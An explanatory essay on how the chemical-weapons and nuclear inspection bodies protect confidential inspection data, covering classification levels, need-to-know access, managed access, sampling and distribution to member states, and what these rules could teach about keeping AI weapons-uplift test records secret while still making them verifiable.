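# Chemical and nuclear inspection secrecy rules as models for protecting AI weapons-uplift test results

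## The two inspection bodies and the problem of secret AI test results

Governments that agreed to bar AI systems from helping people build weapons would need a way to check on one another. A rival would put little trust in a country's assurance that its AI systems give no such help. Tests that measure how much a system helps would provide the most direct evidence. But a weapons maker could learn from the results which system to use and for what, and a rival government could learn how capable its competitor's best system is. Each government would therefore want to see the others' results but have good reason to keep its own secret.

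The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, have dealt with a related problem for decades. Their inspectors learn commercial and military secrets at chemical plants and nuclear sites, and answer to governments that often distrust one another. Both bodies have rules on protecting what their staff learn. Those rules are an obvious place to look for a model, though AI test results differ from a factory's secrets in important ways.

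### What an uplift test measures

An uplift test measures how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out weapons-relevant work, compared with working without it. In an invented example, a testing team randomly splits 100 science graduates into two groups of 50. Everyone gets the same tasks, the same amount of time and an ordinary search engine, and one group also gets the AI system. Graders who do not know who had the AI system then mark the work. If 10 people succeed without the AI system (20%) and 25 succeed with it (50%), the uplift is 30 percentage points. If both groups had success rates near 20%, the test would find no clear uplift, and the government concerned could offer that as evidence of compliance.

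A sceptical government would not accept that number on its own. With groups this small and a true success rate of 20% in both, gaps of about eight points would often occur by chance. A tester can also arrange a reassuring result by choosing tasks so hard that nobody succeeds or so easy that everybody does, since the gap will then be close to zero whatever the AI system can do. To rule this out, an outsider would want to see the tasks, the participants' prompts, the system's answers and the graders' notes. Together with the headline result, these make up the test record.

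The record is also an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm depending on who learns it. A would-be weapons maker could learn from the 50% figure alone that the system is worth using. The transcripts are worse because they may contain the help itself, and the tasks reveal which steps experts consider difficult. So the details that make a result believable are often dangerous to disclose.

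### The OPCW

*Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the OPCW to 29 April 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The Convention bans the production of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. A state bound by the Convention (a "state party") automatically belongs to the OPCW and, under *Article VIII*, cannot lose its membership. There were 193 state parties in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

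The main routine work of OPCW inspectors is verifying the destruction of weapons and visiting industrial chemical plants to check that nobody is using them for banned purposes. The first job has shrunk. Chemistry World reported that the United States was the last member to finish destroying its declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky, and that over 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons have been destroyed worldwide. Inspectors now spend much of their time inside ordinary companies, where the secrets are often commercial. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017) lists some of what an inspector may come across on site, nearly all of which a competitor could use: process flow diagrams, photographs and plans, the technical settings of a production process, the analysis of samples, and lists of customers with the quantities each one bought.

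Three organs run the organisation. The Conference of the States Parties meets each year and has the final say. Each member has one vote, and the Conference decides matters of substance by consensus where it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. It also elects the Executive Council, whose 41 members serve two-year terms and supervise the work between sessions. Article VIII divides the Council's seats by region and, as a rule, keeps 16 of them for countries with large chemical industries. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors. The Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior has headed it as Director-General since July 2026. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

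Distrust among members shows in their votes and statements. Russia lost its Council seat by one vote in 2023 and has failed to win one back every year since. In November 2026 it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. The same week, the British delegation called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention. Its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, cites a nerve agent attack on British soil in 2018 and the use of toxic chemicals in Ukraine. It also names AI as a technology that could help verification but could also change the chemical threat.

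Russia nevertheless remains a member with a vote in the Conference, and it is still entitled to the declarations that Britain and every other member file about their chemical activities. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) requires the Secretariat to routinely give states parties the data they need to be assured that the others comply. An AI body with the same membership rule and duty could not protect its secrets by admitting only friendly states.

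### The IAEA and safeguards

The IAEA is forty years older and has a wider role. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) traces it to a 1953 speech at the United Nations, in which President Eisenhower proposed an organisation that would spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and verify that nobody misused them. The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957. Its verification work is called safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and analysis for confirming that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

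Rockwood explains that a state comes under IAEA safeguards by consenting to them, normally in an agreement with the agency. Joining the IAEA does not give that consent, and states outside the IAEA can accept safeguards. The agency can therefore have safeguards agreements with more states than it has members. The IAEA reported agreements in force with 191 states for June 2025, while CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* gives 181 members for December 2025.

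Under the most common type of agreement, a state gives the IAEA a report of all its nuclear material, a list of its nuclear facilities and the design of each one. Inspectors then check that the report is correct and complete, and that the state has built and runs each facility as declared. Much of the work goes on between visits, through cameras and through seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. The agency therefore learns how each plant is laid out and how much nuclear material it holds. A thief would want both pieces of information, and a rival company might want the layout.

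The IAEA began asking states for more of their secrets after it failed to detect an Iraqi weapons programme, which was exposed in 1991 and had been partly concealed within the nuclear programme Iraq had declared. In its booklet on safeguards, the IAEA (2015) concedes that it had checked declared material well but was poorly equipped to find anything a state had left out. In 1997 its Board approved a model for an additional agreement, which gives inspectors information about research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. An AI agreement might well come to require more disclosure too, since testing the systems a government declares provides no information about undeclared ones.

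All IAEA members meet once a year in the General Conference, but the 35-member Board of Governors, which meets five times a year, has more power. The IAEA Statute authorizes the Board to carry out the agency's functions. Under the Statute, the General Conference elects 22 governors and the outgoing Board designates the other 13, choosing the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and in regions that would otherwise have no designated governor. A simple majority of those voting settles most questions.

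In June 2026, the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to call on Iran to provide complete information on its nuclear material and the design of its facilities (Cakirtekin, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*). By then, inspectors had gone almost a year without the access they needed to verify Iran's enriched uranium. Secrecy rules cannot make a state hand over the information they are meant to protect.

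### The governing texts

The OPCW's secrecy rules are in a dedicated annex of its treaty. The IAEA's Statute has only a short clause on staff secrecy, and most of the agency's secrecy rules are in other documents. "INFCIRC" in the table stands for "information circular", the series in which the IAEA publishes its basic documents.

| Body | Text | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Bans chemical weapons, founds the OPCW and obliges it to inspect in the least intrusive way that still does the job |
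| OPCW | Confidentiality Annex | Sets the rules for protecting confidential information |
| OPCW | Policy on Confidentiality (1997, revised 2017) | Turns the Annex into working procedures, including three levels of classification |
| IAEA | Statute (1957) | Founds the IAEA, authorises safeguards and forbids staff to disclose secrets they learn on duty |
| IAEA | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material |
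| IAEA | INFCIRC/66 | Sets procedures for agreements that cover only particular materials or facilities |
| IAEA | INFCIRC/153 | Sets the content of agreements that cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material |
| IAEA | INFCIRC/540 (1997) | Provides the model for the additional agreement that followed the Iraq discovery |

### The bargain between disclosure and protection

Both systems depend on an exchange in which a state discloses enough to show that it is keeping its word, and the inspecting body protects what it learns and leaves alone what it does not need. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality states that intrusive checks must come with credible reassurance, or states will not accept them. The IAEA Statute gives inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need to account for nuclear material, but forbids staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential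 information they learn through their work.

Either side can abuse this exchange. Inspectors could seek out trade secrets, so OPCW inspection teams may request only what their mandate requires and may not record unrelated information they happen to see. A state could label everything confidential to hide a violation, so the OPCW's policy forbids states from using the label to conceal non-compliance or to withhold data that the Convention requires them to share with other members.

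According to the OPCW, the two aims are "not necessarily in conflict", which is plausible for a chemical plant. An inspector can confirm that a plant makes what its owner says it makes without taking away details of the process. The Annex also allows the most sensitive papers to stay locked up at the plant. The two aims are harder to reconcile in an uplift test, because the tasks and transcripts that would convince a sceptic are themselves sensitive.

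A second difference is who gets hurt by a leak. If a customer list leaks, the company that owns it suffers most, so it makes sense that under the Annex the OPCW may publish any information once the state it refers to agrees. But leaked transcripts from an uplift test could harm people anywhere, and the consent of the government that supplied the transcripts would not protect them. The OPCW's rules partly account for this kind of harm, since the highest classification level covers serious damage to the aims of the Convention as well as to a particular state or firm. But most of the rules put the interests of whoever supplied the information first.

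### The four working parts

Keeping the bargain comes down to four practical matters, and the Confidentiality Annex deals with each of them.

The amount of information an inspection body **collects** limits how much it can leak. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs, and inspectors must keep what they remove from a site to a minimum. For an uplift test, the equivalent choice is whether an international body receives the whole test record, part of it, or only a result that it has some other reason to trust.

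**Classification** sorts the information the body holds by how much damage a leak would do. The state that supplies confidential information normally chooses the level. This reassures the state, but it relies on the state to judge the danger correctly.

**Access** is on a need-to-know basis, so a person's right to read a file depends on a specific task, not on rank. Each job in the Secretariat has a written description of the confidential information it requires. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read confidential files about activities on its territory. These controls apply inside the Secretariat. Member governments must protect the confidential data they receive, and the OPCW can ask them how they do so.

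The rules on **response to breaches** define a breach as any unauthorised disclosure, whatever the intention or consequence. If a state alleges one, the Director-General must investigate. The Director-General must also discipline staff who have violated their obligations and, in serious cases, may lift their immunity from prosecution. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organisation. The organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a state that hands over its secrets bears much of the risk of a leak.

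## What OPCW inspectors may collect and how it is classified

Years before the first inspection, chemical companies and governments worried about losing secrets to inspectors. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that many of those involved thought the treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement. Western industry associations supported the treaty but insisted on protection for business information, and some governments feared for secrets at their military sites. Greco warned that general principles would do little without specific procedures. He also thought the IAEA's experience showed that overly strict secrecy could limit the openness states need to have confidence in a treaty.

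### Collecting only what the inspection needs

The minimum information that the OPCW may require depends on the inspection mandate, the Director-General's written instruction to the team. UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms from the government office that hosts inspections, lists the usual aims. Inspectors check that the site's declaration is accurate, that chemicals are not going to banned uses, and that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. The Convention's Schedule 1 lists chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no other use. Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals that also have commercial uses.

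Even the minimum that inspectors need can include a lot of information. To confirm that none of a chemical has gone missing, they compare the amount that came into the plant with the amount that was used or left the site. Suppose a plant starts the year with none of the chemical, buys 50 tonnes, uses 42, sells 5 and loses 1 as waste. It should have 2 tonnes left, so the inspectors need an explanation if the warehouse is empty. They work from invoices, delivery notes and production records, so they learn who the plant's customers are even though they don't need the names for the calculation.

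OPCW inspectors do not have to take away the records they review. The OPCW's template for preliminary findings, included in the UKNA guide, has a table where the team lists each record's name, date and purpose. The team also notes whether the record left the site, and under what classification, or stayed there in a jointly sealed container. The OPCW can then show what its inspectors relied on without keeping a copy. An AI body could do the same by having its reviewers read the graders' notes where the test took place and file only a list of what they read.

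### Leaving everything else behind

The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality defines information very broadly, so the ban on recording unrelated information covers more than notes and photographs. Dust, used filters and residue on sampling equipment all count, because a laboratory could analyse them. Even dust carried out on an inspector's clothes could reveal a trade secret.

The Policy therefore includes practical precautions. Inspectors may have to clean their equipment again, change clothes before or after a particular task, or leave personal belongings outside an area. They can send affected equipment to the Secretariat under a joint seal and decontaminate it there, with a representative of the inspected state watching if the state wishes. A part that has picked up unrelated secrets can be left at the plant, as can the whole instrument if nothing else works.

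Before the team leaves, it gives the state its preliminary findings and a list of the samples, copies and other material it is taking. The team leader signs the document and the state's representative countersigns it. The Convention's Verification Annex sets out this procedure, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the annex's general rules. Under the Policy, anything the team gathered that is not among the listed and copied material is presumed irrelevant, and the team must return it or destroy it under the state's supervision. British officials also make sure that the team's computer drives are blank.

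The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex similarly limits the inspection report to facts relevant to compliance. The Secretariat must, if necessary, put the report into a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone other than the inspected state.

These rules don't erase what inspectors remember. That is probably tolerable at a chemical plant, because few visitors could reconstruct a process from memory. But an expert who reads a dangerous transcript from an uplift test may well remember the key details.

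### Shielding what is unrelated

When inspectors arrive, a state can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and it can take its own steps to protect them. These steps are usually called managed access.

The rules for challenge inspections, which a state party can request when it suspects another of cheating, have the fullest list of measures for protecting sensitive information. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Two other measures deserve more attention because they limit what inspectors learn while still giving them evidence.

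One way to protect commercial secrets is to test a sample only for scheduled chemicals and the substances they break down into. Inspectors then learn whether these are present but nothing about the rest of the mixture, which might be a commercial recipe.

The other is random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter. If a state is hiding something in one of 20 buildings, inspectors who pick 5 at random have a one in four chance of entering that building. The state keeps 15 buildings private but cannot know in advance which 15. Reviewers of an uplift test could also choose transcripts at random, which would expose less of the record and still make tampering risky.

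A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the hidden object or area is not used for a prohibited purpose. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. UKNA advises British companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use arouses suspicion and leads to more requests for information.

The right to shield applies only to things unrelated to chemical weapons, which limits its value as a model. In an uplift test, a similar right could protect the AI company's training methods and its customers' data, but not the tasks or transcripts, because inspectors would need to examine them.

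### How information becomes confidential

Information becomes confidential under the Annex if a state designates it so, and the state need not give a reason. It also becomes confidential if the Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the state concerned or the mechanisms for carrying out the Convention. This second route protects information that a state forgot to mark and material that the Secretariat produces itself.

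The first route applies to a state "from which the information was obtained and to which the information refers". This wording suits a government that declares its own factories, but it suits AI testing less well because one country's institute may test a system built by a company in another country. The information would then be obtained from the first country but refer to the second, and the wording does not make clear which government could demand secrecy.

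The Director-General must weigh the damage that disclosure could do, and the "particular or selective advantage" it could give to a person, a company or a state, against two reasons for openness: the need for effective verification and the benefit of telling people in general terms how the Convention is working. A state may consider the same factors when it marks its own information, but the Policy does not require it to.

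The sensitivity of information also depends on how much damage a leak would do to whoever supplied it and how much advantage it would give others. The two often go together, since a leaked process setting hurts one company by helping its rival. But a leak of weapons-relevant information might greatly help a would-be weapons maker and do little direct harm to the government that supplied it. Although the OPCW's definitions of its three classification levels mention only damage, an AI body would need to give advantage a lot of weight.

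### The three levels

| Level | What unauthorised disclosure would do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW RESTRICTED | Prejudice the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or the interests of a state, organisation, company or individual | General reports on verification, information owed to all states parties, routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
| OPCW PROTECTED | Possibly cause substantial damage to any of these | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished technical details of plants and products, general cost information |
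| OPCW HIGHLY PROTECTED | Cause serious damage to any of these or to the Convention's aims, including damage to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, process diagrams, site photographs, detailed customer lists |

The contents the Policy gives for each level are examples, and a state can depart from them. States' declarations of their chemical activities appear under all three levels, because one government may consider routine what another considers very sensitive. Declarations for two similar plants in different countries can therefore have different markings.

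The Secretariat strictly controls even unclassified information from member states and does not make it public without the consent of the state that sent it, according to guidance for national officials from the OPCW (2008).

A long document often contains material at different classification levels. The whole document must carry the marking of its most sensitive part, but its author can also mark each paragraph separately or move the secrets into an annex, which makes the harmless parts easier to share later. An uplift test record would divide fairly naturally in this way, with the headline result in one part and the tasks and transcripts in others.

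### Control by the supplier

A state chooses the classification level of the information it supplies, and nobody else can change that level without the state's written consent. This rule, called originator control, still applies when the Secretariat uses the information in its own documents, so an official cannot lower the level of a sensitive figure by copying it into a new report.

If a state sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General gives it a provisional classification level and promptly consults the state. The rule is stricter during an inspection, when inspectors must treat unmarked sensitive material as HIGHLY PROTECTED unless the state specifies otherwise.

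For information that the Secretariat generates, the author proposes a classification level and the Director-General makes the final decision. A document that draws on confidential sources must start at a level at least as high as that of the most sensitive source. It can go higher, because a compilation may reveal more than its parts. For instance, a table of every plant's output could show a country's total capacity, even though a single plant's output might reveal little. The Director-General or an authorised official must approve any exceptions to this minimum.

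These rules make it much easier to keep information secret than to disclose it. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state that supplied the information sets an end date. Other states that hold the information, and senior Secretariat staff who use it, can ask for a different level if they have a clear operational need, but the supplier can refuse. The Secretariat needs a state's written consent to declassify even its own documents if a reference to that state influenced the original level. Declassifying a document does not make it public, because release is a separate decision.

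The Annex calls for a system that ensures the "justified durability" of secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with indefinite secrecy by default. The Policy encourages periodic reviews, partly to reduce the amount of archived material that is no longer sensitive, but these achieve little if the state concerned does not reply.

Originator control can also give too little protection to information that could harm outsiders. The Policy requires the OPCW to change the classification level of information when the state that supplied it asks. The Director-General may first discuss the consequences with the state but cannot refuse. Under the same rule, a government that supplied a dangerous uplift transcript could lower its protection, and the body holding it could only advise against the change.

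### One sample, from plant to summary

In a hypothetical case, inspectors visit a plant that makes a pesticide ingredient and want to confirm that it has not produced any undeclared scheduled chemicals. They ask for a sample from a waste tank. A plant employee normally takes the sample while the inspectors watch, and the state may keep a portion or a duplicate to check the result later.

The team analyses the sample at the plant if possible, and the state's representatives have the right to be present. If the results can stay at the plant under restricted access, the Secretariat never has to classify them, although the inspectors must still protect them at the highest level. In this case the plant has no suitable laboratory, so part of the sample goes abroad. UKNA describes sending samples abroad as a last resort in Britain.

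At least two OPCW-approved laboratories must then analyse the sample. Because they might discover something unrelated to compliance, such as an ingredient the company wants to keep secret, the Policy requires them to sign secrecy agreements. Afterwards the laboratories destroy what is left of the sample or return it to the Secretariat, and the state learns which they did.

Neither laboratory finds an undeclared scheduled chemical. The Secretariat puts the relevant results in the final inspection report, with details of the laboratories' equipment and methods. It also prepares one sentence for wider circulation: "Sampling at the site found no undeclared scheduled chemicals."

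| Item | Likely level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | HIGHLY PROTECTED | The state; inspectors use this level if it does not choose one |
| Laboratory results | HIGHLY PROTECTED | The Director-General, who normally needs the state's consent to go below the sample's level |
| Inspection report | PROTECTED, or HIGHLY PROTECTED if it contains results at that level | The state, for what draws on its information; the Director-General, for the rest |
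| One-sentence summary | RESTRICTED | The Director-General, normally with the state's written consent to the lower level |

The summary in the last row contains nothing that a competitor could use, but it normally starts at the highest classification level because it draws on laboratory results classified at that level. Removing the sensitive content does not automatically lower the classification.

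Other governments have reason to believe such a brief summary because the inspectors chose what to sample and watched a plant employee take the sample, and two laboratories checked it. A one-sentence result from an uplift test would need similar support, which classification cannot provide.

### When the state and the inspectors disagree

The Convention divides the decision about what is relevant between the state and the inspectors. If the state alone decided, the rule against using secrecy to conceal a violation would have little effect.

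During interviews, the state can object that a question to plant staff is irrelevant. If the team leader insists that it is relevant, the inspectors put the question to the state in writing. They cannot force an answer, but they can record a refusal and any explanation in their report. After full consultation, the state may not object to including information in the preliminary findings if the team maintains that it is relevant to compliance under the team's mandate. The state can add written comments to the final report, but it cannot remove the finding by claiming confidentiality.

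The classification level determines only how carefully people must handle the information. A high level does not release the state from its duty to share data with the other members.

Physical access is harder to enforce because the state controls entry. Inspectors have no power to uncover a reactor that a company has covered and calls a trade secret, even if the company offers no other evidence of what the reactor is for. If this prevents them from ruling out the production of Schedule 1 chemicals, they can report the problem, and the OPCW may record an "uncertainty". The Director-General must then ask the state for clarification and, if that does not settle the matter, inform the Executive Council without delay.

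An advantage of this procedure is that nobody needs to prove a motive. Inspectors who see only the cover may be unable to tell an honest company protecting its design from a dishonest one hiding a weapon, and either way they lack the evidence they need. According to UKNA, an uncertainty suggests to all the other members that the state is not complying. In Britain, the company can also be prosecuted for failing to give inspectors enough access.

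UKNA describes uncertainties as very rare, which could mean that states seldom hide anything or that inspectors seldom object when they do. The procedure also depends on inspectors noticing that something relevant is missing, and they have little chance of that if the violation is at an undeclared site. A challenge inspection is meant for such cases and can take place at any site, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. UKNA reports that no state has ever requested one, so governments have tested the strictest rules on access and secrecy only in practice exercises.

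## How the OPCW stores inspection data and who may read it

The inspection report on the hypothetical pesticide plant now goes to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. It contains laboratory results, so suppose it is classified HIGHLY PROTECTED, the highest level. Strict rules apply to the rooms, computers and people involved in handling such a file. But the Convention entitles every member, including rival governments, to some HIGHLY PROTECTED information.

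### Arrival and storage

Inspectors may take only the confidential material that work under the Convention requires from a plant to headquarters. Under the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, governments must send confidential files through an official representative, and a registry records their receipt and source. The Secretariat keeps a record of everyone it gives a file to, inside or outside the organisation.

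The Policy requires a register of staff and visitors in the building, including after working hours. Some areas need special access arrangements, including the file stores, the laboratory and the offices that process declarations and inspection reports. The OPCW (2024) reported that the Secretariat finished strengthening its most critical areas against forced entry in 2023. The entrance lobby then got a secure compartment with new turnstiles and floor-to-ceiling glass, according to the OPCW (2025).

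The Confidentiality Annex also requires the Secretariat to store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant, as far as effective verification allows. The Secretariat must use codes for this. Suppose the pesticide plant's file is labeled only with a number, and the list matching numbers to plants is in a different safe. A thief who took the file would learn about a manufacturing process but might not know whose it was.

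Codes are less effective at hiding a plant's identity when a document's contents reveal it, as a site plan might. They would protect the results of an uplift test even less. Few companies build the most capable AI systems, so a reader might guess which company a transcript came from, and hiding the company's name would not make dangerous instructions in the transcript any less dangerous.

### Computers, copies and destruction

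The OPCW has a classified computer network for confidential electronic files. Only staff with the right clearance may use its servers, printers and backup devices, and the Secretariat must supervise and record all repairs, because someone with access to the hardware may be able to read files without a password. The Policy also requires a log-on procedure that stops people from using a colleague's identity. The Secretariat records each time a staff member opens a confidential file and regularly audits the records.

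System administrators are harder to control because they need wide powers to keep a network running, and those powers could let them open files they have no reason to read. In 2024 the OPCW introduced a tool to manage and monitor administrator accounts. The OPCW was also modernising the software that handles industry declarations. That project was 40% complete at the end of 2024 and was expected to finish at the end of 2026, a year later than planned.

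The Secretariat should record who has had access to a confidential file, with the date and time. For HIGHLY PROTECTED material, it must also be able to tell who has the information now. An official who wants to copy the pesticide report needs the recorded consent of an authorised senior colleague, unless a standing order covers it. The colleague can require someone else to supervise the copying.

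Each copy has a number, and the Secretariat records who receives it. If a copy leaks, investigators can start with its recipient. Spare copies go back to a filing clerk, who records whether they file or destroy each one. The Director-General must also issue procedures for destruction, including approved methods for each kind of material, a register of destroyed material and the use of witnesses.

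The Office of Confidentiality and Security supervises these controls, and a separate office audits them. Staff may not discuss confidential matters anywhere they cannot control who hears. But an authorised reader could photograph a screen or repeat its contents to someone else without any log recording it.

### Papers that stay at the plant

The OPCW can keep the most sensitive papers out of reach of burglars and hackers at its headquarters by leaving them locked up at the plant. The Annex allows this for documents that inspectors need only on site. According to the Policy, it is an option in most inspections for material such as process diagrams and detailed customer lists.

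The disadvantage is that the inspected side keeps the evidence about itself. A plant could replace a diagram between visits, so a joint seal on the container is useful. Security may also be weaker than in The Hague, because under the Policy, plants and the government offices that deal with the OPCW are asked to meet the Secretariat's minimum storage standards only "to the extent practicable".

Reviewers who read uplift transcripts where the test took place could use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, instead of a seal. If someone later altered a transcript, its code would no longer match the one the reviewers had noted. Comparing the codes would not detect a transcript that was false from the start.

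### Who in the Secretariat may read a file

Under the need-to-know rule, a Secretariat chemist evaluating the pesticide plant's samples would need the laboratory results, but the director who manages her department's budget probably would not. The rule covers even the diplomats who sit on the OPCW's Executive Council.

Each staff member's job description sets the scope of their access, but permission to read anything PROTECTED or HIGHLY PROTECTED must also refer to their particular duties. Permission to read HIGHLY PROTECTED material must be in writing and specific to the case. Only certain senior managers can give permission, and only to staff they supervise. The Director-General makes the final decision in disputes about who needs to know something.

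A state receives 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see its data. This gives it time to raise concerns, though the clearance rule gives it no veto. For inspectors, the OPCW's notice that it proposes to appoint them meets this requirement. The rule could also create a lot of paperwork. In 2024, 80 states declared industrial facilities, so an analyst who worked on all their declarations could require 80 notices.

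Many staff will eventually leave for other jobs, some of them in government. The Annex forbids staff to tell any state, including their own, or any organisation or person outside the Secretariat what they learn about a member state through their work.

Each employee also signs a secrecy agreement that covers their time at the OPCW and the five years after they leave. A separate paragraph of the Annex forbids them to disclose confidential information even after their employment ends, and sets no time limit. The Annex does not explain how the two rules fit together. The agreement is probably an additional personal contract for a limited period, and the duty of secrecy continues after it expires.

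A five-year secrecy obligation would be too short for an AI body's staff if it were their only one. The AI system in an uplift test might be obsolete by then, but a transcript explaining a difficult step in making a weapon could still be useful.

Staff training and incentives support these rules. Managers must consider an employee's record of protecting information when they evaluate performance. The OPCW held nearly 100 training and awareness sessions on security and confidentiality in 2023, almost twice as many as in 2022.

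### Why rivals receive classified files

A classification level governs only how people handle a document and does not limit who receives it, although in everyday use a higher secrecy marking suggests fewer readers.

Paragraph 2(b) of the Annex requires the OPCW to share compliance data routinely with member states. The duty covers states' initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the Convention says all members must receive. The Policy confirms that members receive this information even if it is HIGHLY PROTECTED. It describes their need to know as "unconditional", and Secretariat staff do not have to seek approval each time they send it.

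| Document | Secretariat staff | Other member governments |
|---|---|---|
| Annual declaration that covers the pesticide plant, even if HIGHLY PROTECTED | Those whose work requires it | All of them, routinely |
| General report on verification results | Those whose work requires it | All of them, routinely |
| Full inspection report on the plant | Those whose work requires it | Not under the routine rule for declarations and general reports |
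| Papers locked up at the plant | Inspectors, during a visit | None routinely |

A government that wants a document not covered by the routine rule needs a specific reason, such as clarifying whether another state is complying. The Director-General or one authorised senior official must approve the request, and any state that supplied the information or is described in it must normally agree. The OPCW must, if necessary, release inspection reports in a less sensitive form, but paragraph 2(b) contains no similar instruction for declarations.

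Foreign governments can see a trade secret in a chemical company's declaration even if it has a high classification level. The classification only obliges their officials to protect it. The company can protect the secret better by leaving it out of the declaration if the Convention does not require it.

Eight states have declared that they possessed chemical weapons, and one of them has asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected. The OPCW's public report on 2023 therefore names the other seven and calls the eighth "a State Party". But all OPCW members are entitled to each other's declarations of chemical weapons, so the other 192 governments have a right to information that the OPCW leaves out of its public report.

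Sharing declarations lets governments check one another without relying entirely on the Secretariat. A country can compare its record of exports with what the buyer's government says it imported. But a mismatch is only weak evidence of cheating, because mismatches are common. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers of scheduled chemicals between members in 2023 that were above the declaration threshold.

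The IAEA, by contrast, does not routinely circulate one state's safeguards data to all the others. An AI body that copied the OPCW's rule would have to decide whether to routinely circulate only headline results or transcripts too.

### How files reach governments and what happens there

Governments and the Secretariat have traditionally exchanged classified files by diplomatic pouch. This can cause delays and make states late with their declarations, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). In its 2008 guidance, the OPCW asks national officials not to send classified information by email, ordinary mail, courier or fax. If they do, the Secretariat protects the material once it arrives but cannot guarantee that nobody read it on the way.

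Governments can also exchange confidential information with the OPCW electronically, through the Secure Information Exchange System. The Policy requires any method of sending such information to ensure that it reaches the right destination, that only authorised people can read it and that the recipient can verify the sender. Governments have been slow to adopt the system. At the end of 2024 it had 126 active users from 66 states, about a third of the membership, up from 119 users from 63 states a year earlier.

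A government that receives a file must protect it according to the file's OPCW classification level, which generally means at least as well as it protects its own information of similar sensitivity. The government may use the information only in connection with its rights and duties under the Convention. If the OPCW asks how the government handles the information, its answer must name the individuals who have received it.

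These duties rely heavily on governments' good faith. The Director-General can request regular reports from every government, but a written assurance is weaker evidence than an inspection. The OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) calls the support and cooperation of states essential to the integrity of the system. National standards also differ, so a declaration sent to every member is only as safe as the least careful government keeps it. That risk may be acceptable for a list of chemical plants, but it would be hard to accept for an AI test transcript that could help someone build a weapon.

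### Laboratories and observers

Some people outside the Secretariat also need confidential information to do work for the OPCW. The largest group is probably staff at the laboratories that analyse samples. At the end of 2024, the OPCW had approved 30 laboratories in 25 states for environmental samples and 18 in 14 states for biomedical ones.

The Director-General or one authorised senior official must approve a laboratory's access to confidential material, and the Secretariat must notify the state concerned. The Secretariat may first assess how well the laboratory protects information. The laboratory's secrecy agreement binds each person who will see the material, and they should learn no more than their task requires. A chemist may share results with a colleague only if the colleague also has a work-related reason to see them and written authorisation from the OPCW.

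An AI body might need similar rules for outside experts who grade uplift tests. The OPCW's laboratories can often work on a sample without knowing much about the plant it came from, but an expert judging whether an AI system gave useful help with a weapon has to read what the system wrote.

In a challenge inspection, the state that makes the accusation may send an observer, who can learn confidential information if the inspected state grants access. The observer must follow the same secrecy rules as everyone else. The accusing government must ensure this and have penalties available comparable to those for its own officials. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well this would work between hostile governments.

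### Release to outsiders

In the Policy, "release" means approved disclosure outside the OPCW and its members' governments, for example to a journalist or another international organisation, so sending a declaration to 193 governments does not count. The rules for release are much stricter than those for routine distribution. A rival government may automatically receive a HIGHLY PROTECTED declaration about the pesticide plant, but a newspaper cannot get even an unclassified fact about the plant without the state's consent or a decision by the member states.

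The Director-General can publish general information about how the Convention is working, as long as it does not relate to a particular state. The Director-General can also publish facts about the OPCW itself, except those that concern its security or its employees' privacy, and unclassified information about a state if that state asks or agrees. Requests for anything else go to the Executive Council or the Conference.

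The OPCW can publish even confidential information that refers to a state if that state consents. In 2024 Ukraine asked OPCW experts to examine a grenade and soil from a trench, and two laboratories separately found a riot control agent. The OPCW then published the full report at Ukraine's request.

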